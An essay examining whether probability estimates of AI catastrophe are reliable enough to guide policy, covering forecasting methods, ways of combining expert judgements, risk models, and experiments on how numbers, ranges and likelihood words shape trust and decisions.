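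Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei the same day by promoting a bill he and Sanders had written to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and preferred voluntary commitments, so either proposal would face resistance from the White House. The choice between them depends heavily on how much risk would remain after careful work. Someone who thinks it would still be 20% has much more reason to choose a ban over a 60-day wait than someone who agrees with Amodei that it would be very small.

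## The dispute over using AI catastrophe probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base burdensome measures on forecasts of human extinction. The two Princeton computer scientists did not object to academics making such forecasts or companies using them. They were mainly concerned about restrictions on AI development, such as limits on releasing models openly.

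Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that a state limiting people's freedom owes them reasons that reasonable people could not reject. They argue that a number alone does not meet this standard. A forecaster could justify the number with past cases, a reliable theory or a good record of judgement, but they think forecasts of extinction from AI have none of these.

### Past cases and theory

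Insurers estimate a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have suggested using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases don't help resolve the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

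A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have no case of an asteroid wiping out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. Researchers have compared AI with the brain to guess how much computing a human-level system would need, but the comparison does not help anyone judge whether people could control such a system.

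Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that many serious risks have no clear reference class and that people forecast them anyway. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus. In mid-December 2021, its users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their figure rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade.

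This is one success, chosen after the outcome was known, and the forecasters could compare the case with earlier invasions. It shows that people can turn scattered evidence into a useful probability without a formal model, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so for an event as unfamiliar as extinction.

### Forecasters' records

A forecaster who cannot explain a probability may still deserve trust if their earlier forecasts were good. Scott Alexander makes this case for one-off events in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that the best forecasters are well calibrated on political events, so a trader would do better using their figures than guessing. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely.

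Narayanan and Kapoor agree that probabilities for one-off events can make sense in principle, but doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction. They also argue that even a long track record would not reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the forecaster is wrong about only one event in 100, and only slightly.

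Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the lowest probability G gives is ε, the average scores differ by roughly ε², while the effect of luck on those averages is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of forecasts. F therefore needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts to be reasonably sure of beating G, which is 100 million when ε is 1%.

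But this calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and most of the luck cancels out. About 1,100 questions with true probabilities below 1% would then give F roughly a 95% chance of winning. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, so someone who gives 1% to hundreds of one-in-a-million events will soon look wrong when none of them happens.

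With hundreds of resolved questions, researchers can therefore generally detect whether forecasters exaggerate rare risks. Nobody has that many resolved questions resembling extinction from AI, so the reference class problem applies here too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rule pushes forecasts up, because a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They acknowledge that an uncertain forecaster does best by reporting the mean. The mean is also the right summary for a risk-neutral decision, so this effect alone would not make the forecasts too high for policy.

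### Acting without a number

Rejecting a 10% estimate does not show that the risk is low. Alexander points out that 50% is the right probability for heads whether a coin is fair or biased in an unknown direction. He thinks someone who knew nothing about AI should also give 50% for extinction. People give lower figures because they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

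The 50% figure depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, as with the climate panel's emissions scenarios. Total ignorance does not support any particular figure, including a low one.

Governments have to decide whether to adopt safety rules even when the probability of catastrophe is disputed. If a rule is worth its cost only when that probability is above 1%, a government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability were 1% or lower, even if it refuses to give a number.

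Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help across a range of risk levels, including negligible risk. They think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Hickman asks what range they mean and how much the danger would increase. A reader commenting on their essay asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for a research programme. But a catastrophe would also harm people who never agreed to take the risk, so a government that does nothing owes them a justification too.

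*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that precautions are warranted without a precise estimate if there is even a 1% chance that the next decade will bring technology that people can't be confident humanity would survive. That 1% chance is easier to defend than a 1% chance of extinction, because the technology might turn out to be safe. But the argument still depends on defending 1% as a minimum, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk.

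### Whether numbers make people clearer

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply that label only to someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. They think experts are expressing vague fears as numbers, and that officials take only vague fears from those numbers.

One of Hickman's own examples shows how easily people mishandle small probabilities. She imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise their estimate of existential risk to one in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-1,000 risk contributes one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could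 have found the mistake if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "more worried" instead of giving numbers.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, repeated Narayanan and Kapoor's argument after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gave an estimate of more than 10% over ten years. She called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She also shortened his period to "by 2030".

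### Objections from people who fear AI

Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike P(doom). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has complained that asking for the number is unhelpful, although Shendruk lists his estimate as more than 95%. One problem is that "doom" covers several events. Someone who gives a 50% chance of AI taking control and a 20% chance of extinction might answer "45%", and a listener could easily mistake that for the chance that everyone dies.

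P(doom) also combines how dangerous the technology is with how people will respond to it. Suppose one person sees a 25% chance that anyone will build superintelligence, and an 80% chance of disaster if they do. Another is certain that someone will build it, and sees a 20% chance of disaster when that happens. Both have a P(doom) of 20%, but the first has a much stronger reason to support a ban.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction than for a probability. This moves the discussion to what governments should do. Others who work on AI risk have objected that every policy leaves some risk, so people answering the question have to decide privately how much they would accept.

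Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that the probability of a catastrophe can be low only because people will act to prevent it. If people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid is close to zero, but they still need to deflect asteroids. Analysts can avoid this confusion by estimating the asteroid risk without human action. They can't do this for AI, which exists only because people build it, and whose developers make it more controllable partly to sell it. The reader concluded that probabilities were useless here, but that goes too far. An analyst can still compare the risk under two specified policies without imagining a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe.

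### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts report how strong the evidence is on each side. He illustrates the idea with a six-sided die on which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

- **Belief** is the share of the evidence that supports an outcome. Only one face definitely has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6.
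- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome. Two faces are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- **Probability**, if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, is 1/3.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C / (C + N). For the die, these numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

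Very different views can produce the same probability. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25. An expert with the first view claims to know everything relevant, so belief and plausibility are both 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. A minister given only the 25% figure could not tell which view the expert held.

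But the second expert's 25% depends entirely on the formula, which leaves out the 99.6% of the weight assigned to ignorance. Splitting that weight evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give about 50%. Lohn's method shows how much weight is on ignorance, but someone who needs a probability still has to choose how to treat that weight.

Lohn also uses the method to reinterpret the 2023 study in which a concerned group started at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1%. The concerned group's view could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the sceptical group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then have had the same belief in catastrophe (0.0005) and disagreed only about the evidence against it. Lohn doubts that this was the real disagreement, because the groups gave different arguments, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

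### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they mean certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the views are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0].

The analyst then multiplies the experts' figures. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert supports catastrophe and the other rules it out. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance.

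| What the remaining 85% and 80% mean | Dempster's rule: belief, plausibility | Yager's rule: belief, plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32%, 100% | 32%, 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 4.2%, 4.2% | 3%, 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | 7.8%, 58% | 7.6%, 59% |

The same two answers, 15% and 20%, can therefore produce a combined belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Asking the experts directly how much they don't know would remove much of that variation.

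Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Dempster's rule, with no weight assigned to ignorance, combines the starting figures from the 2023 study into a probability of about 0.03%, which is lower than either group's estimate. The rule treats the concerned group's 25% as further evidence against catastrophe because 25% is below one half. The ordinary average of the same figures was 12.6%.

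Dempster's rule can produce absurd results when experts strongly disagree, as in a paradox that the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. In an AI version, one expert is 99% certain that AI will escape control and gives 1% to an engineered pandemic. Another is 99% certain that nothing will go wrong and also gives 1% to the pandemic. Dempster's rule makes the pandemic certain because it is the only outcome both experts allow. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, which is sensible but gives a government almost no information.

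For experts who have read the same research, as most AI experts have, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' figures in each category and rescales the results. For the two experts in the table's last row, it gives a belief of about 5%, between their individual figures. Zeros cause problems for this method too. If the views are [0.2, 0, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], catastrophe is the only category to which both experts give a non-zero figure, so the method in his worked example puts catastrophe at 100%.

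Lohn accepts that the rules can give strange results, and that experts may be worse at judging belief than probability because they have had less practice. He cares more about clearer communication than about accuracy. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers could show a government where research would help most, but they may not settle whether to act, because a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% fall on opposite sides of almost any decision threshold.

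### Estimates built from parts

Another response to Narayanan and Kapoor is to break the risk into smaller pieces that experts can check. American regulators assess nuclear reactors this way, combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that the method does not transfer directly because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways the assessment did not include.

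Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm in society. At each stage, they place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card then summarizes the risks.

Broad ranges convey uncertainty more honestly than exact figures, but the uncertainty grows when the ranges are multiplied. If a disaster requires three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in 1,000. Missing a path to harm makes the estimate of total risk too low. Some writers start from the ways humanity might survive and multiply the chances that each will fail, so missing a way to survive makes their estimate too high. If there are five independent ways to survive, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is about 3%, but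 an analyst who overlooks two of them will calculate 12.5%.

### A model of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack. Each model has four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss in dollars. For example, if 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5% success rate and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected annual loss is $50 million. If AI raised each input by 20%, the loss would roughly double.

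The model they examined most closely covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. They first used past attacks and expert review to estimate the losses without useful AI. They divided an attack into necessary steps, such as getting into the network, and multiplied the chances of success at each step, given success at the previous one.

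Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI would help. For each of a set of tasks from two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, they judged how an AI system able to solve it would change the inputs. Each expert gave a best guess, a low and a high figure, and a level of confidence, then revised them after a discussion. As in Rasmussen's reactor study, a computer sampled from these ranges, taking one expert's at a time, to produce a distribution of annual losses.

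In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss. But the nine experts worked only on the ransomware model. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five experts, and had one human expert check its answers for implausible values. On ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the increase were much larger than the language model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The distribution of losses based on the human estimates was also so skewed that its mean was higher than three-quarters of the simulated losses, so reporting the mean would give a very different impression from reporting the median.

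Some of the experts' answers were also odd. One gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. They published the numbers so that experts could see which input they disagreed about, which they could not see from a single P(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker here because cyberattacks are common, and analysts can compare parts of the model with real losses. Estimating criminals' success from a test score still depends on judgement, but investigators can check the estimate as attacks happen, whereas nobody can check an extinction model this way.

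### Thresholds for risk and for ability

A regulator or company can use such estimates to set a risk threshold, the highest combination of likelihood and harm that it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model. They instead used capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that capability thresholds were still the most common approach, though researchers had proposed adding numerical risk levels.

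Companies can test capabilities more easily than they can estimate risk, but a capability threshold doesn't show whether the safeguards it triggers are sufficient. If a safeguard blocks 90% of misuse, the remaining risk may be trivial or intolerable, depending on how many people attempt misuse and how much harm each could do. A company can address this by using a risk threshold indirectly. It first decides how much risk to accept, then estimates which capabilities would raise the risk above that level.

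Wisakanto and colleagues saw regulation moving towards the use of numbers, citing the EU AI Act's emphasis on quantifying uncertainty when evaluating AI systems. But putting an error range on a test result is a much smaller task than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

Many AI developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds compared with a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers choose different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. The choice of baseline can also hide growth in the total risk, because each release may seem to add little if the company compares it only with the one before.

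## Experiments on single figures, ranges, words and missing numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that probabilities of AI catastrophe give officials only vague fears. Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman declined to give a number because any number would imply too much precision. Researchers have tested similar claims by showing randomly chosen groups the same information in different formats, then comparing what people understood, how far they trusted it and what they decided. Most participants were members of the public asked about ordinary subjects such as unemployment, but a few experiments recruited military officers and intelligence officials.

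### What readers take from a likelihood word

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, has tested how the public interprets the IPCC's likelihood words. Dialogue Earth reports that in one early experiment, he and his colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report. In one sentence, the panel called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. By "very likely" it meant a probability of at least 90%.

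The team later repeated the test with about 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Most took the heat-wave sentence to mean a probability of around 70%, according to Fordham Now. That reading implies a 30% chance that the panel is wrong, at least three times what the panel intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, across all the sentences, only 27% of readers interpreted the words as the panel did.

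Printing the numbers beside the words raised that share to 40%, so most interpretations still did not match the panel's. The improvement was greatest for the most extreme words, where correct readings doubled. The test is strict for these words, since "virtually certain" starts at 99% and an answer of 98% counts as wrong.

Readers interpreted the panel's terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they underestimated how sure it was of its main findings. The same error would make a rare disaster seem more likely. If people misread "very unlikely" by as much as they misread "very likely", they would take it to mean about 30% when the panel means 10% at most. An official who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" to reassure people may therefore alarm them.

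Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC print numbers with its words and let authors give a narrower range when the evidence allows, such as "likely (65–75%)". He pointed out that some readers prefer words and others numbers, so printing both suits each group. Another solution is to build the scale from the meanings that people already give to each word. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and readers understood their scales better than the official ones of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence.

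Heads of government can misread words too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the general who wrote the report had meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. If the report had given the 30% figure, Kennedy might still have approved the invasion, but he would have known that his advisers expected it to fail.

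### Ranges, caveats and trust

Experts often leave out uncertainty because they expect that mentioning it would reduce the public's trust in them. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one experiment, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows their average ratings.

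| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Single figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Single figure and sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Readers noticed the uncertainty in both the range and the sentence, but only the sentence clearly reduced their trust. When the team combined all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

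A range seems to work better with a central figure. In one of the experiments, people trusted an unemployment figure less when they saw only "between 17,000 and 215,000" than when they saw only the central figure of 116,000. Trust did not drop when they saw both. The climate panel's 2013 range for climate sensitivity and Japan's two ranges for the Nankai Trough had no central figure. But "116,000 (±99,000)" also lowered trust, even though it gives the same information as the central figure and range together, so readers may partly have been reacting to an unfamiliar notation.

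Van der Bles and colleagues halved the width of the range for some readers and doubled it for others, but readers found the number about equally uncertain whatever the width. Without context, few people know whether a margin of 71,000 unemployed is large. This is a serious problem for catastrophe estimates, because ranges of 3–20% and 0.1–20% can lead to different decisions about a sea wall, and a reader who notices only that there is a range will miss the difference. Telling readers where the decision threshold lies might help, though these experiments did not test that.

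The results were similar for a politically divisive number, net migration from the EU. People who disliked immigration trusted the figure less in every format, but adding a range did not affect them differently from anyone else. In October 2019, the team also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. These readers had volunteered for a survey and already trusted the statisticians, so the result may not apply to a hostile audience.

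*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports an international survey experiment on Covid-19 statistics with 10,519 people. In the published version, an unquantified caveat again lowered trust in the information more than a range did. It lowered trust in the source in only one of the paper's two studies.

All these experiments concerned quantities that statisticians had already measured, such as unemployment, and compared ranges with vague caveats rather than with likelihood words. They give experts good reason to replace "there is some uncertainty" with a range, but they do not show whether the public would trust "a 5% chance of catastrophe" more than "a catastrophe is unlikely".

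### Uncertainty about the future

The psychologist Lauren Howe and her colleagues tested predictions of sea-level rise on a representative sample of 1,174 Americans. One group read that the sea would rise about 4 feet in the next century. A second group also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read both that and a best case of 1 foot. Adding both cases raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Howe writes in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that those readers also considered sea-level rise a more serious problem.

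Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This eliminated the benefit of giving a range, and the share with high trust fell 4.9 percentage points below that of people who had read only the 4-foot estimate. The climate panel's 2007 report also gave a range for sea level and warned that faster ice flow could add an unknown amount.

However, the storm-surge statement introduced a new danger as well as admitting ignorance, and people may have trusted the scientists less because the message had become more frightening or more complicated. Chance is another possible explanation. If the researchers split the sample evenly among the six combinations of messages, each group had about 200 people. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to ten points, so both effects need replication.

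In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) report five survey experiments on Covid-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Stressing a projection's uncertainty reduced trust in science in some contexts. Downplaying the uncertainty increased support for science-based policies, at least in the short term. Support for using models to guide policy also rose by 21% when accounts emphasized the most alarming projections.

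These results are compatible with Howe's, because adding a range to a projection is different from emphasizing that the projection is uncertain. The political setting also differed, as the parties fiercely disputed Covid-19 models in 2020. Kreps and Kriner found that criticism from Democrats damaged trust more than criticism from Republicans, perhaps because people expected Democrats to defend the science.

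### When the forecast changes or the unlikely happens

In the Covid-19 experiments, a later reversal in the projections reduced the benefit of sounding certain and in some cases lowered trust in science. Officials who expect to revise a figure therefore risk eventually losing the benefit of leaving out the range.

Earlier statements can also make people less willing to accept a new figure. In April 2020, researchers showed 1,900 Americans the latest official projection of coronavirus deaths and reminded some of them that President Trump had played down the threat. The reminded participants were less likely to change their own estimates in response to the projection and trusted the government less. Participants had a financial incentive, so this is better evidence than an opinion survey.

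A forecaster can also lose credibility without making a mistake. An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, but when it does, people who were told it was "unlikely" may conclude that the forecaster was wrong. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark tested how much credibility forecasters lost in this situation. Forecasters lost the least when they had stated the probability as a number, and it made no difference whether the number was a point estimate or a range.

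One likely reason is that people take "20%" to mean the event could happen, but hear "unlikely" as a prediction that it won't. On this evidence, critics are more likely to hold a word against an expert than a number, although experts often worry about the number. The advantage of a number may be smaller for very rare events, because someone who gave a disaster a 0.1% chance would have trouble persuading survivors that the forecast had been reasonable.

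### Decisions made with numbers or words

Trust matters to governments mainly because it affects what people do. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) tested decisions directly in three experiments. Participants played the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some received only a forecast of the overnight low temperature, while others also received the probability of freezing.

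The managers who knew the probability made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. They salted more often when it was worth the cost and wasted less salt when it wasn't. When the forecasts became less accurate, managers who had only the temperature grew reluctant to act, but those who also had the probability were less affected. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice and a probability together worked best.

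If salting a road costs $1,000 and letting it freeze costs $6,000, salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 17%. A manager who sees only a forecast low just above freezing can't tell whether that chance is 10% or 40%. The finding about advice counts against the recommendation by Japan's earthquake committee that governments give residents only a danger rank. But a road manager makes the same choice many times and sees the results, whereas a city may decide once about a disaster that never comes.

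Some intelligence scholars fear that numbers make a guess look like solid evidence and so encourage officials to act too readily. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* on American and foreign officers and civilian officials attending military colleges, and on members of the public recruited online. Participants read fictional cases about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. In one version of the rescue, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected location, and others that the probability was 65%. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they supported acting.

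| Participants | Cases they read | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 officials at another college | Hostage rescue, "likely" or 65% | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

Numbers made the public more cautious, and officials too in at least one case. They did not make anyone rush to act. The first group of officials also reacted strongly to numbers in the "likely" version of the hostage rescue, where their support fell by 0.92 points, but numbers had no clear effect on them in the other cases. The evidence that numbers make officials more cautious therefore comes almost entirely from that one case. In the second group, numbers also raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11.

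Part of the effect may come from how people understood the words. If an officer takes "likely" to mean 75%, then reading 65% should reduce their support for the raid. In that case the number corrected a misunderstanding and did not make the officer more cautious in general. Either explanation counts against the fear that precise figures encourage recklessness. But the probabilities in the hostage case ran from 50% to 80%, and participants were rating imaginary missions, so the experiment cannot show how a minister would react to a 1% chance of extinction.

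Readers often see several figures for the same risk. W. Kip Viscusi (1997) found that people given two conflicting estimates put more weight on the higher one. In the 2023 study of AI forecasters, the concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. A reader who weighted the two equally would arrive at about 10%, while one who gave the higher figure two-thirds of the weight would arrive at about 13%. Publishing the full spread of opinion is more honest than picking one estimate, but it may leave the public more worried than a simple average of the experts' estimates would.

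### How much accuracy rounding loses

A more precise format is useful only if the extra precision contains information. Hassabis objected to giving a P(doom) because he thought it does not. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether extra precision is informative in world politics, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave percentage probabilities for 380 events, such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date.

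The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 60% chance, the score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, if it happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't.

The team then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its band. Phrases such as "we judge that" indicate only that something is more likely than not, so they divide the scale into two bands. A forecast of 2% becomes 25%, and if the event doesn't happen, its score worsens from 0.0004 to 0.0625. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence divide the scale into three bands. American intelligence guidelines use seven likelihood words, and the team tested both an older version with equal bands and the current version, which has narrow bands at the ends. The table shows the average increase in error.

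| Forecasters | Seven bands, narrow at the ends | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Even untrained people's forecasts became less accurate when the team rounded them, so their percentages contained more information than the words would have. The superforecasters lost the most accuracy, though the averages exaggerate this because their errors were so small to begin with that a tiny increase could be a large percentage. Their median loss was 142% with two bands and 1.7% with the current official scale.

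Most forecasters, then, lose very little by using seven well-defined words. This supports organizations that prefer words, provided they publish a meaning for each one and readers know it. The harm comes from phrases such as "we judge", and from using confidence levels as if they were probabilities. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence".

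However, the Brier score is a poor guide to how much precision matters for rare disasters, so a scale can do well in this test and still be too coarse for them. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and an analyst rounds it to 3%, the middle of the lowest official band. The expected score worsens by (0.03 − 0.001)², or less than 0.001, which would barely show in the table. But if a city's barrier is worth building only when the probability exceeds 2%, the rounding would reverse the decision.

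Forecasters in the tournament also had clearer questions and shorter horizons than are possible for most catastrophes. They made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. They all gave percentages, which the team rounded afterwards, so the team did not compare numbers with words that forecasters had chosen themselves.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser compared percentages with words and found that words did better in one respect. They randomly assigned officials and members of the public to answer 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, with either a percentage or one of seven phrases. People who gave percentages were more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. This may be because someone who is fairly sure starts at 100% and comes down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

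The two findings can both be true. Most tournament forecasters had made dozens of predictions and some had received an hour of training, while the people in the experiment answered a list of unfamiliar questions once. Precise numbers probably help people who have learned to use them, but make other people's errors more visible. Training may not take long. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments of probability. Experts in AI or earthquakes would have time for such training, but it is uncertain whether the benefit would extend to events with no track record.

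### Refusals and rare catastrophes

None of these experiments compared an expert who gives a probability with one who openly refuses to. Participants who read vague caveats about unemployment, or read that storm surges were unpredictable, still saw a figure. Their lower trust suggests that people dislike uncertainty with no stated limits, and an outright refusal might bother them more. But people might respect an expert who admits not knowing.

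The reason for refusing to give a number probably matters too. A listener could find Hassabis's worry about false precision honest and Morgan Dwyer's answer to New York's council evasive, or the reverse. Withdrawing a figure, as American nuclear regulators did in 1979, is a different case from refusing to give one. The Covid-19 experiments come closest to testing withdrawal, but participants saw one projection replaced with another, not removed altogether.

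Researchers have also rarely tested the formats on extreme risks. The top of the widest unemployment range was about 13 times the bottom, and the top of the sea-level range was seven times the bottom, whereas in the 2023 AI study the concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics'. People who barely notice when a range doubles in width may also not notice the difference between 0.1% and 1%, though a precaution is worth ten times as much at 1%. Even for sea-level rise, which governments have planned for since at least the 1990s, *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea level assessment* calls the research on presenting uncertainty "limited and not systematic".

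*Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI risk, concludes from the 2020 trust experiments that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary of the results for unemployment and migration figures, but the experiments did not include a probability of AI catastrophe. The Harvard event survey did ask about one, but it measured the effect of an entire talk and did not compare formats.

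Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply. They could show each person, at random, Altman's "very low", Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade, a range with a central figure, or a refusal to give a number, with the reason. They could then ask what probability the expert seemed to have in mind, and let each person divide a real sum of money between themselves and a charity that works on the risk. The donations would show whether the format affected people's behavior as well as their stated beliefs.
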